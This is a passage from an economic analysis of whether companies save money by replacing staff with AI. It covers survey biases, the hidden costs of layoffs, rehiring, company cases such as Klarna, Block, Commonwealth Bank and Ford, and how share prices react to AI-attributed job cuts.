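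Forrester's analysts also write in *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* that every week they hear from a client whose chief executive has announced a plan to replace a fifth of the staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, they say, the client has no tested AI system ready to do the work. These companies came to Forrester for help, so the ratio probably doesn't hold for employers in general, but it suggests why some would need to rehire soon after cutting staff.

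### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Much of the conflict between these surveys comes from differences in who was surveyed. Careerminds surveyed only HR leaders who had made layoffs, and Gartner's 350 companies were all large and already using automation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms cut jobs because of AI and 16 of those later rehire. In a representative survey, 95% of firms would report no such cuts, while in a survey of the 50, 32% would report rehiring. Both figures would be correct, and the firms that rehired would make up 1.6% of the total.

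Company size explains less of the difference between the two surveys than one might expect. Orgvue surveyed large organisations, which are more likely to cut jobs for AI. But Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, so large firms count for more in their results too. Even so, 89% of the American answers show no effect on jobs.

The questions differ too. Central banks ask about the total number of employees. A company that dismisses 20 support agents because of AI and hires 20 engineers to work with it can truthfully report no effect on that total, but it would still count toward Orgvue's 39%. Wording also matters. When Orgvue later asked American HR managers for the main reason for redundancies, 43% named economic conditions and 31% named company restructuring, which leaves at most 26% for AI and all other reasons combined.

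AI washing could distort survey answers too. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the job-search site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money problems do, according to NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*. This habit may help explain why 78.8% of the HR leaders surveyed by Careerminds blamed technology such as AI for their layoffs, while employers attributed only 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. The gap is very wide, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts organisations and the second counts jobs.

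The surveys' commercial sponsors benefit from findings that employers regret layoffs. Careerminds and Orgvue sell software meant to prevent badly planned layoffs, and Robert Half earns money when companies hire. These interests affect which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, though they don't make the figures false. The central banks have less to gain from any particular answer, so their surveys are a better guide to how many firms have replaced staff. But the central banks did not ask whether those firms saved money or rehired anyone, so the commercial surveys provide nearly all the survey evidence on those questions.

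## What layoffs cost the firm that makes them

In the payback formula, severance pay is part of the one-off cost K. Other costs come later, because the remaining staff may work less well or resign, the firm may have to hire again, and years later it may run short of experienced people. Researchers measured most of these costs in layoffs unrelated to AI, so the figures apply to AI replacement only if staff react similarly.

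### Severance and notice

Block, a payments company, has published one of the few cost estimates for an AI-related layoff. In February 2026 it announced that it would dismiss 4,000 people, which it described as a bet on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). In a regulatory filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Block expected charges of $450 million to $500 million, including the non-cash cost of employees' shares. That is $112,500 to $125,000 per job.

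HODL FM reported that the company offered laid-off staff 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, along with $5,000 and six months of health cover. Someone with five years at the company would get 25 weeks' salary. On the same salary terms, the invented support company would pay its 60 agents $1.7 million in total, most of its one-off budget of $2.1 million.

Block is an extreme case, since half a year's pay for 40% of its staff comes to about 20% of annual workforce spending. In Korn Ferry's *The High Cost of Severance*, Tom McMullen, a pay specialist at the consultancy, puts severance at under 1% of workforce spending in a normal year and rarely above 5% even in a large restructuring. Orgvue's *Myths and reality* puts Fortune 500 companies' total severance at $49.7 billion in 2025, though fewer than 10% of their restructurings mentioned AI or automation.

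A layoff also costs the firm wages during the notice period, even if AI already does the work. US law requires larger employers to give at least 60 days' notice of a mass layoff (Martin, 2025, *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*).

### Lost output among those who stay

ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, found that individual productivity fell by nearly an hour a day after layoffs and recovered within a few months, according to Recruiting News Network's *7 Hidden Costs Of Layoffs That Fortune 500 Leaders Overlook* (2025). That is about 18 hours a month, so three months of this would add up to 2.6% of a full-time working year. But computer activity is only a rough measure of output.

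Martin, an economist at the employer review site Glassdoor, studied 304 layoffs at 197 companies between 2021 and 2025. Current employees' ratings fell by 0.16 stars out of five, and the share who gave one or two stars rose from 14.0% to 17.6%. Martin treats employees who give one or two stars as disengaged and multiplies the increase in their share by Gallup's estimate that a disengaged employee costs 34% of salary, which gives a cost of 1.2% of payroll in the first year. Martin measured the fall in ratings but assumed that a bad rating means lost output.

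Researchers also disagree about how long the damage lasts. In Martin's data, ratings had not fully recovered after two years. Revelio Labs' *Can Company Morale Ever Recover After Layoffs?* found that overall satisfaction recovers within a year and ends up higher than before, although ratings of senior leaders and company culture never fully recover. It also found that some ratings start to fall about five months before the announcement, so part of the decline probably comes from whatever trouble led to the layoffs.

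### Job insecurity and the gains from AI

Fear among the remaining staff could also reduce what the firm gains from AI, if they are supposed to work with it. Ma (2026) argues in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that layoffs blamed on AI make employees fear for their jobs and turn them against the technology, which offsets the expected productivity gain. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied millions of Glassdoor reviews, about 10,000 earnings call transcripts, companies' financial results, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. Their project covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

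Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews as a whole, and those about job security were the most negative. Sentiment towards AI dropped sharply when firms announced AI layoffs. Firms whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, but managers' optimism was not significantly related to productivity.

The evidence that layoffs worsen sentiment is fairly good, because researchers can compare employee reviews from before and after each announcement. Worse sentiment is only associated with lower productivity, and cause and effect could run the other way. Where an AI tool works well, employees like it and get more done. A badly run company may also introduce AI clumsily, make layoffs and have low productivity, without any of these causing the others. Ma's article treats the link as causal but doesn't estimate its size, so a firm can't include it in a payback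 calculation.

Reviews that discuss AI are also scarce. An analysis reported in Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) found 4,278 such reviews for S&P 500 companies between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of fewer than nine per company. The people who write reviews are not a representative sample of staff. According to Allwork.Space, Glassdoor found that reviews critical of AI were six times as likely to mention layoffs, but cautioned that this partly reflects where AI-related change is concentrated.

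Fortune (2026) reports that some chief executives link layoffs to AI partly to motivate the remaining staff to adopt it. Hans De Witte, a work psychologist at KU Leuven, calls the belief that frightened employees work harder "dangerous" and says a great deal of research contradicts it. A company could test whether fear of job loss increases adoption by giving similar teams the same AI tool and promising some of them, chosen at random, that nobody will lose a job over it for a year.

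### Resignations

*Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008), the most quoted study on resignations, used company-level data from several industries. It found that cutting 1% of the workforce leads to a 31% increase in voluntary turnover the next year, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company*.

The 31% is a relative increase in turnover. *Before You Do Any Firing* (The Big Game Hunter, 2008) reports a turnover rate of 13% at companies that had laid off as little as 0.5% of their staff, compared with a little over 10% at companies without layoffs. *Keep Layoffs from Killing Performance* (i4cp, 2009) puts the difference at 2.6 percentage points. In a company of 1,000 people where 104 normally resign each year, a 31% increase means 32 extra resignations after a layoff of only 10 people.

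The rule can't hold for large cuts, because it would mean that a 10% layoff quadruples resignations. Some of these companies may also have been doing so badly that staff would have left without a layoff.

An extra resignation after a layoff costs the firm money only if it has to replace the person. If the firm wanted to shrink further, the resignation saves it the severance pay. But the firm doesn't choose who resigns. In Martin's data, the extra job seekers after a layoff were disproportionately people paid at least 15% more than Glassdoor would predict for their role, which suggests that their employers valued them.

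Martin puts the cost at 4.1% of payroll in the first year:

- Voluntary turnover is normally 13.5% a year.
- Layoffs raise it by 40%, or 5.4 percentage points.
- Replacing each person costs 75% of a year's salary, within a commonly cited range of half to twice the salary.

The 40% is the weakest of these figures. It is the rise in the number of current employees who wrote a Glassdoor review and then started a job application. Many more people wrote reviews, but reviewers were no more likely than before to apply for jobs. Some reviewers may already have been looking for work and written a review only because the layoff gave them something to write about. With the older study's 2.6 points, the cost would be about 2% of payroll.

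### Lost know-how and rehiring

Fortune (2023) calls the know-how a firm loses when it dismisses staff impossible to quantify, and gives the example of Northwest Airlines, which could not rehire pilots fast enough. A firm that replaces people with AI needs some of their knowledge to set up the system and check its answers, so the risk is greatest if it dismisses them before the AI works.

Which laid-off employees firms rehire gives some indication of whose knowledge they miss. *Layoff Boomerangs*, a study by Visier, which sells workforce analytics, examined the personnel records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large companies. High performers were rehired at a rate 120% higher than other laid-off staff. The rate was 68% higher for managers than for non-managers, and 42% higher for people with 10 to 15 years' service than for those with shorter or longer service.

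In data from 2018 to 2024, 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. Given those dates, most of these layoffs had nothing to do with AI. The figure also leaves out jobs that the firm gave to somebody new. It is not comparable with the 32% rehiring figure in Orgvue's survey, which counts organisations rather than people.

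Visier estimates that rehiring cost the finance industry $19 million in 2024. The estimate assumes that the industry dismissed 83,000 people, rehired 7.5% of them at an average salary of $100,000, and paid them 3% more than if they had stayed. But the 83,000 had together earned $8.3 billion a year, so the extra pay is about 0.2% of the wages saved.

Severance is the larger waste. Rehired employees return after just under six months on average. On Block's terms, someone with five years' service would have received 25 weeks' pay by then, so the firm would have spent nearly as much as it would have by keeping them, and got no work in return. Iktimal Daneshvar of Korn Ferry suggests that keeping people longer may cost less than paying severance and rehiring a few months later. If the firm hires someone new instead, it also has to recruit and train them. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Sunday Strategist*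 (2020) cites estimates that this costs up to 60% of salary, or up to twice annual pay once lost productivity is included.

### Does a layoff cost $1.27 for each dollar saved?

News reports often quote a figure of $1.27 spent for every $1 saved through layoffs. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* gives it alongside the Visier data but credits it to Orgvue. In Kelly's *The £5 billion layoff trap*, Orgvue explains that it modelled the figure using assumptions about severance, lost productivity and higher attrition, taken from a Bloomberg article, *The True Cost of Layoffs*. The figure is therefore a modelled estimate, and Orgvue does not state the period it covers.

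The period matters because the firm pays severance once but saves the wages every year. Oliver Shaw, Orgvue's chief executive, has said that layoffs often cost more than they save in the first 18 months. If the $1.27 spent per dollar saved refers to those 18 months and the costs then stop, the firm breaks even after about 23 months and spends 38 cents per dollar saved over five years.

The size of the cut matters too. The next table assumes severance of half a year's pay and uses Martin's estimate that disengagement and resignations together cost 5.3% of the remaining payroll.

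| Share of staff cut | Cost per $1 saved, first year | After two years, if staff recover after one | After two years, if they don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.51 | $0.75 | $1.26 |
| 10% | $0.98 | $0.49 | $0.73 |
| 40% | $0.58 | $0.29 | $0.33 |

On these assumptions, the cost in the first year is $1.27 for a cut of about 6%. Small layoffs look worst because they upset everyone who stays but save few salaries. With the lower estimate for resignations, the first column would be $1.11, $0.79 and $0.55. The difference between small and large cuts is probably narrower than the table shows, since losing 40% of their colleagues is likely to harm the remaining staff more than losing 5%. The savings in the table are gross wages, with AI fees and oversight not yet deducted.

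Orgvue's own figures don't fit a large, lasting loss of productivity. Kelly's *The $40 billion secret* reports that Fortune 500 companies with shrinking workforces cut staff by 10% and had 4% less revenue in 2024 than in 2022. Their revenue per employee rose by nearly 7%, compared with less than 2% at companies that grew, where revenue rose by 14% and staff by 12%. The shrinking companies may have sold or closed their least productive businesses, so this doesn't prove that the cuts helped. The ride-hailing company Lyft is another counterexample. In 2023 it spent tens of millions of dollars on a restructuring that it expected to save $330 million a year (HR Brew, 2023).

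Older research on how layoffs affect company performance is mixed. Most of the studies reviewed by Nominal News find no evidence that layoffs made to cut costs improve financial results, but companies that downsized in anticipation of market changes did better afterwards. Chen and colleagues (2001) found that profitability and labour productivity rose after layoffs, though at companies that had been underperforming. Weak companies often recover somewhat whatever they do, so the layoffs may explain only part of the improvement. According to Fortune (2023), Gartner holds that the savings tend to disappear within three years.

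If the AI does the work of the people it replaces, these layoffs may resemble the anticipatory cuts more than the cost-cutting ones. The remaining staff then have less work to take over than after an ordinary layoff, but they may have more reason to fear that they will be replaced next.

### Fewer juniors to become seniors

The payroll data suggest that firms are hiring fewer beginners. If so, any resulting shortage of experienced staff will appear long after a normal payback period. *It's time to debunk the myth that layoffs save companies money* (Burton and Confino, 2023) describes banks that cut junior staff in the 1980s and were short of experienced people twenty years later.

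A firm can foresee this and still stop training. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and spends $20,000 worth of senior lawyers' time on training. The trainee does routine work worth $85,000, so the firm gains $5,000. Then suppose an AI system can do $50,000 of that work for $10,000. The trainee is now worth $45,000 to the firm, which is the $35,000 of work the AI can't do plus the $10,000 of AI fees avoided. The firm therefore loses $35,000 a year on the trainee, or $105,000 over three years of training.

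A trained lawyer may be worth far more than $105,000 to the profession, but rival firms can hire that lawyer at the market salary without paying for the training. The firm would break even if the trainee accepted $25,000 a year. Many trainees can't live on that, and a bank is unlikely to lend them the difference because it can't repossess what they learn. Each firm therefore does best by leaving the training to others.

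Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo study this kind of bargain between one expert and one novice, and ask when AI makes it no longer worthwhile. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) extends the question to a whole economy, where it also matters which expert each novice learns from. In the model, people work first as novices and then as experts. Novices learn tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, and end up with that expert's level of skill. They compete for places with the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay can't fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

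When machines take over some routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. In a simplified example, two experts with skill levels of 10 and 6 each train four novices to their own level, so the next generation's skill averages 8. After automation, each expert keeps two novices. The other four work for experts at level 3, who can now afford to operate. All eight novices still have jobs and output rises at first, but the next generation's average skill falls to 5.5.

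Ide finds that this can leave present and future generations together worse off than if nobody had adopted the technology. The outcome reverses if automation saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but it shows only that junior employment has weakened, not who now trains the juniors. Anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms, as the model would predict.

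### What attrition avoids

A firm that waits for people to leave pays no severance and spares its staff the shock of layoffs. This should also prevent most of the extra resignations that follow layoffs. In Visier's *Healthcare organization achieves $400,000 savings and avoids layoffs*, a hospital with falling patient numbers reduced its nursing staff this way. Under union rules, a layoff would have removed the newest nurses, who had cost the most to recruit. The case did not involve AI, and Visier published it to promote its software.

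Whether waiting for staff to leave costs less than severance depends on how many jobs the firm wants to cut. At a turnover rate of 13.5% a year, a 10% reduction takes about nine months, and each surplus job costs a little over four months' pay on average, less than severance of half a year's pay. A 60% reduction, like the one at the invented support company, takes more than six years, and the average surplus job costs about 2.7 years' pay. Support departments with much higher turnover would reach that reduction sooner.

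A firm that cuts staff through attrition still loses know-how, because it has even less control over who leaves than in a layoff. Its employees may still feel insecure about their jobs. Cai, an accounting researcher at Columbia Business School, links generative AI to less hiring, more worry about job security among employees, and lower employee ratings of chief executives. Attrition also makes the training problem worse if the firm stops hiring altogether, since nobody replaces the juniors who are promoted or leave.

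## Company cases and share prices

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, has reduced its workforce largely by not replacing people who leave. Cases like this can show what happened after a company used AI in place of staff, which payroll data and surveys rarely do. However, most of the figures come from the companies themselves, some of which sell AI.

### Klarna

In February 2024, Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, Fortune (2024) reported. By November 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had raised the figure to 853 and put the saving at $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). That is about $70,000 per agent if the saving covers one year, or about $40,000 per agent per year if it accumulated from early 2024.

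Klarna also began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, the Associated Press reported (Bussewitz, 2026). But the amount of work Klarna credits to the chatbot rose over the same year, so the company was correcting its approach rather than returning to the old system.

The number of employees kept falling too, as Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)* shows:

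| Date | Klarna employees |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 6,011 |
| December 2023 | 5,545 |
| December 2024 | 3,422 |
| September 2025 | 2,907 |

Siemiatkowski puts natural attrition at about 20% a year, according to Fortune (2026). The 15% drop in the first nine months of 2025 is almost exactly what that rate produces if nobody is replaced. The 38% drop in 2024 is nearly twice what that rate can explain, which means many people must have left faster than usual or for other reasons.

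These figures are weak evidence about the chatbot's effect on jobs, because Klarna outsources customer service. Suppliers would have employed most of the agents whose work it took over, and many of any new agents. Most of the 3,100 jobs that disappeared from Klarna's own payroll were in other kinds of work.

Klarna reported that between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2025, its revenue grew by 104%, operating expenses fell by 8% and headcount fell by 49%. Revenue per employee reached $1.24 million, and then $1.4 million in early 2026, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. Revenue growth alone would have doubled revenue per employee, even if headcount had not changed.

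Customer service cost per transaction is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. Finextra reported in 2025 that it had fallen by 40% since early 2023, and Klarna says customers remained as satisfied as before. But the cost per transaction also depends on growth. It would have fallen by the same 40% if spending on service had stayed flat while transactions rose by two thirds.

Klarna's profits are a poor test of whether replacing staff with AI saved money. City AM links the company's earlier losses to a fast-growing loan product, for which Klarna has to set money aside as soon as it lends. According to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026), Klarna made a profit in the first quarter of 2026 but missed profit expectations in the third, with a net loss on revenue of $1.01 billion. The loss was smaller than a year earlier, and Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributes the better results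 to higher payment volume and slower growth in transaction costs. A $60 million saving is less than 2% of Klarna's yearly revenue, so it could be real and still have little effect on whether the company makes a profit.

### Salesforce and IBM

The business software company Salesforce cut 4,000 workers in September 2025 and credited its AI product Agentforce with replacing some support engineers, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026). The cuts were about 5% of its roughly 80,000 workers.

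Salesforce does not seem to have reversed the cut. In August 2026, it announced another 133 job cuts, its third round of the year (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). These fell mainly on engineers, and the official filings do not mention AI. Revenue growth had picked up after six weak quarters, so falling sales were not the reason for the cuts.

Salesforce has a commercial reason to credit its own AI for the job cuts. If each of the 4,000 jobs cost $100,000 a year, cutting them saved $400 million a year before the cost of the AI. Agentforce passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in May 2026, and in June Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin (Salesforce, 2026). Persuading customers that AI can replace support staff may therefore be worth more to Salesforce than the wages it saved.

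In May 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had still risen, because the company had more to invest in areas such as programming and sales. Two hundred jobs are less than 0.1% of IBM's workforce, so any savings would be too small to see in its accounts. IBM also sells AI to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

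### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Cash App and Square, dismissed over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team could do more and better work with the AI tools Block was building, according to AP's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI when unveiling job cuts*.

Block's restructuring had cost $495 million by September, and the company expects it to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. If that estimate subtracts the cost of the AI, the payback period is about seven months.

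However, Block might have cut many of these jobs without AI. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. It then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Part of the saving from February's layoffs therefore comes from correcting earlier overhiring.

Block's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of how much it saved. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, report that adjusted operating income rose from $480 million to $923 million, while losses on loans and other receivables rose by 65.6% to $601.7 million. Gross profit rose by 22% to $3.24 billion. The fall in other costs can be calculated from these figures:

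| Third quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | Effect on operating income |
|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | +$580 million |
| Higher losses on loans and other receivables | −$240 million |
| Lower other costs (calculated) | +$100 million |
| Adjusted operating income | +$440 million |

Other costs fell by about $100 million, roughly half the quarterly saving Block's forecast implies. The layoffs may have saved more than that if other spending, such as marketing, rose. About $80 million of the drop came from product development, where spending fell by 11% to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The article presents falling costs and rising gross profit as a sign that AI is doing the work of departed staff.

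24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes Block's higher operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending, with new consumer loans up 40% to $19 billion. The results show that Block could keep growing for at least two quarters with a much smaller staff, but not that the staff cuts raised its operating income.

Block began cutting jobs again on 4 November, in customer operations, risk operations and training content, but did not disclose how many. In its message to staff, it referred to better tools for routine tasks but did not mention AI. In February, Dorsey had defended a single large cut by arguing that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. Like Salesforce, Block wants to sell its AI tools to other companies, and it expects its first revenue from them in the fourth quarter.

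### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of an AI voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Instead, calls increased and managers had to arrange overtime, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

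CBA reversed the 45 job cuts in August after weeks of pressure from employees, according to Information Age. The bank apologised and let the affected staff keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it admitted that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

The plan to cut 45 jobs looks too large even if the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as forecast. That is about nine calls per person each working day. If a call takes ten minutes, including any notes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, the work of nine full-time agents. The bank may have counted other work as well, but based on calls alone, it planned to cut about five times as many jobs as the bot could have replaced.

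Commonwealth Bank has since continued with both AI and job cuts. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that the bank is extending an AI system that directs customers to the right kind of support. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) cites a union count of more than 1,000 jobs cut in the first nine months of 2026, after a record annual profit of A$11 billion. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles. Many of the cuts were in technology, and the bank called the September round "structural" and "operational". The well-known reversal therefore covers a very small share of the jobs the bank has cut.

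### Ford

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. They review designs, train younger colleagues and improve the AI tools. In a statement printed by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said that it added them "through internal promotions or new talent", so some never left. Ford is nevertheless often described as a company that replaced engineers with AI and had to take them back.

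Charles Poon, a vice president at Ford, said the company had wrongly believed that feeding its design requirements into an AI system would be enough to produce high-quality cars. Many veteran engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Ford has not said that it dismissed engineers because of AI.

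The engineers probably cost little compared with the problem they were hired to solve. At an assumed $200,000 each, they cost $70 million a year. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so the engineers would pay for themselves by preventing 1.5% of that. Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, says quality improvements are saving hundreds of millions of dollars.

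It is impossible to say how much of this the veterans achieved, because Ford also reorganised its engineering and quality teams in 2023 and still uses AI vision systems, with more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. Ford also expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. The case is good evidence that AI could not do this work without experienced people, but it gives no figure for what a failed replacement costs.

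### Why some cuts lasted

The table compares the six cases on the points that seem most likely to matter.

| Company | Type of work | AI proven first? | How staff left | People for hard cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Customer questions | Partly | Attrition; fewer outside agents | Too few until 2025 | Mostly held |
| Salesforce | Technical support | By its own account | Job cuts | Part of the team stayed | Held so far |
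| IBM | Routine HR work | By its own account | Unclear | Unclear | Held, with hiring elsewhere |
| Block | Many kinds | Unclear | Layoffs | Unclear | Held so far; more cuts |
| Commonwealth Bank | Phone enquiries | No, calls rose | Planned redundancies | Yes, with overtime | Reversed in weeks |
| Ford | Design and quality checks | No | Veterans had left earlier | Too few | 350 engineers added |

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both used AI for ordinary customer questions, but Klarna's chatbot lasted while the bank had to reverse its job cuts. The fact that routine work is easier to replace therefore doesn't explain the two outcomes. The clearest difference is that the bank cut jobs before the bot had reduced its agents' workload. Even a good success rate would not have been enough if the bot handled only a small share of all contacts, as happened in Taobao's trial.

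Firms may also misjudge the workload because they don't know everything their employees do. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that organisations spend too little time working out where people add value before they automate. Bookkeeping and similar procedures are often poorly documented, so a firm may discover a missing step only after the person who did it has left.

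Reducing staff through attrition makes mistakes easier to reverse, though it doesn't make the AI work better. A company that loses 20% of its staff a year is only about 10% smaller after six months, when it can start hiring again. Commonwealth Bank also suffered little harm because the 45 employees still worked there when it changed its mind. Ford had already lost many of its veterans by the time it understood what they knew.

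A cut to support staff that has lasted a year is much better evidence of success than an equally old cut to engineering staff, because mistakes in support become visible sooner. A bank sees within days that its phone queues are getting longer, but a design fault may not lead to a recall until years after the car is sold. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, calls warranty and recall costs a lagging measure.

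It is also too early to judge the layoffs at Block. Its losses on loans and other receivables grew faster than its new consumer loans. Nothing suggests that the layoffs caused these losses, and Block's finance chief reports strong repayment. But if a smaller team had become worse at judging risk, the third-quarter results might not show it yet, because bad loans take time to appear.

Six cases can't prove any of these explanations. An AI system is also easier to call unproven once the company has reversed the cut. A fairer test would record how each firm measured the AI before the layoffs and then follow all the firms, including those that never appear in the news.

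### How cases reach the press

Companies often announce AI layoffs but seldom announce refilling the jobs. Lucy Beaumont of the assessment company SHL told Bussewitz that firms don't always publicise their reversals, partly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. Commonwealth Bank's reversal of 45 job cuts became widely known because a union fought the cuts and announced the result. Without a union, the reversal could have gone largely unnoticed.

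Successful replacements can go unreported too. A firm that leaves ten support jobs unfilled while its chatbot handles more questions has nothing to announce, and it may prefer to avoid attention. Reporters are more likely to write about the firm if it later has to bring people back.

News stories can't show how common rehiring is, because the press may report lasting cuts and reversals at different rates. Suppose 100 firms replace staff with AI, and 30 of them later reverse the cuts. If the press reports half of the reversals but only one in ten of the lasting cuts, readers see 15 reversals and 7 lasting cuts. About two thirds of the published cases are then reversals, although most of the replacements lasted. If firms hid most of their reversals, news coverage could instead make rehiring look rarer than it is. Surveys of firms that cut jobs have faults too, but they are a better guide.

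Lists of AI layoffs can also leave out how much work AI took over and what it cost. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024) gives neither figure for Uber, which planned to cut 10% of its customer service jobs and linked the plan to embracing AI. It also gives neither for monday.com, a software company whose management says its layoffs were not meant to replace employees with AI.

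### Share prices after AI layoffs

Share prices may be a more neutral test, because investors lose money if they believe false claims. Market Briefs reports that CNBC tracked 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, all in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25%.

It is not unusual for shares in 13 of 23 companies to fall. If each company's shares were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a one-in-three chance of 13 or more falling. The 25% average fall covers only those 13 companies. If shares in the other ten had risen by 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

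But the market had been reaching record highs, so shares that merely kept up with it should mostly have risen. An even chance of rising is therefore too low a benchmark, and the group may have done worse than the count suggests.

The examples also cover different periods, and the share price falls have other possible explanations. Salesforce shares fell about 32% over eight months, during which investors worried that AI would disrupt the whole software industry. Nike shares had fallen about 35% since January, while US tariffs reduced margins and the Iran war raised costs. Market Briefs also cites Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, whose shares had fallen 54%, but Fiverr is not in the S&P 500.

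Goldman Sachs found that shares fell by about 2% on average after companies announced layoffs that they presented as automation or restructuring, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*. Shares fell further when companies cited restructuring, which suggests that investors were not reacting mainly to AI.

Goldman Sachs also found that the companies making cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industry, while their investment spending, debt and interest costs were growing faster. Investors may therefore have taken the layoffs as a sign of trouble. These findings don't establish the headline's claim that AI layoffs "drive" share prices down.

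### What an event study would need

Economists test how news affects share prices with an event study, which compares a share's movement after an announcement with the movement they would have expected without it. For AI layoffs, such a study would have five steps:

1. List every AI-attributed layoff at listed companies over a set period, not just the famous ones, and find when investors first learned of each.
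2. Use earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market.
3. Choose the same short window for every company, such as the day before the announcement to the day after.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual return and average the results.
5. Exclude announcements that came with other major news, or compare them with similar companies that released similar news without AI layoffs.

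The part of the return that the market doesn't explain is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds when the market does. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 2% on the day of the announcement, the share should fall by 2.4%. If the share actually falls by 4%, the abnormal return is −1.6%. Someone who ignored the market's fall would attribute the whole 4% to the layoff.

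A short window matters because random price changes add up over time. If each share's random daily moves have a standard deviation of 2.5% and the companies' moves are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average abnormal return across 23 companies is about ±1.8 percentage points over three days and ±13 points over eight months. A study of this size could barely detect Goldman Sachs's 2% over three days and could not detect it over eight months.

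Longer windows also include unrelated news. Klarna's shares fell by about 59% between its stock market launch in September 2025 and February 2026. They fell sharply again in August after the company lowered its outlook and announced that its finance chief would leave (Pizzolato, 2026, *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook*). Anyone who used Klarna's share price to measure the effect of its chatbot would attribute all of these losses to the chatbot.

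Even a one-day share price move can be hard to attribute to layoffs when other news arrives at about the same time. Salesforce shares fell 9.45% in one day in November 2026 as investors dealt with both a report of new layoffs and a cyberattack (Silverman, 2026, *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*). Block's shares rose 15.3% on 4 November, the day it told more employees they would lose their jobs. SmartArena's *Block* (2026) points to the strong results and higher forecasts released the evening before, but notes that no single event can reliably explain the rise.

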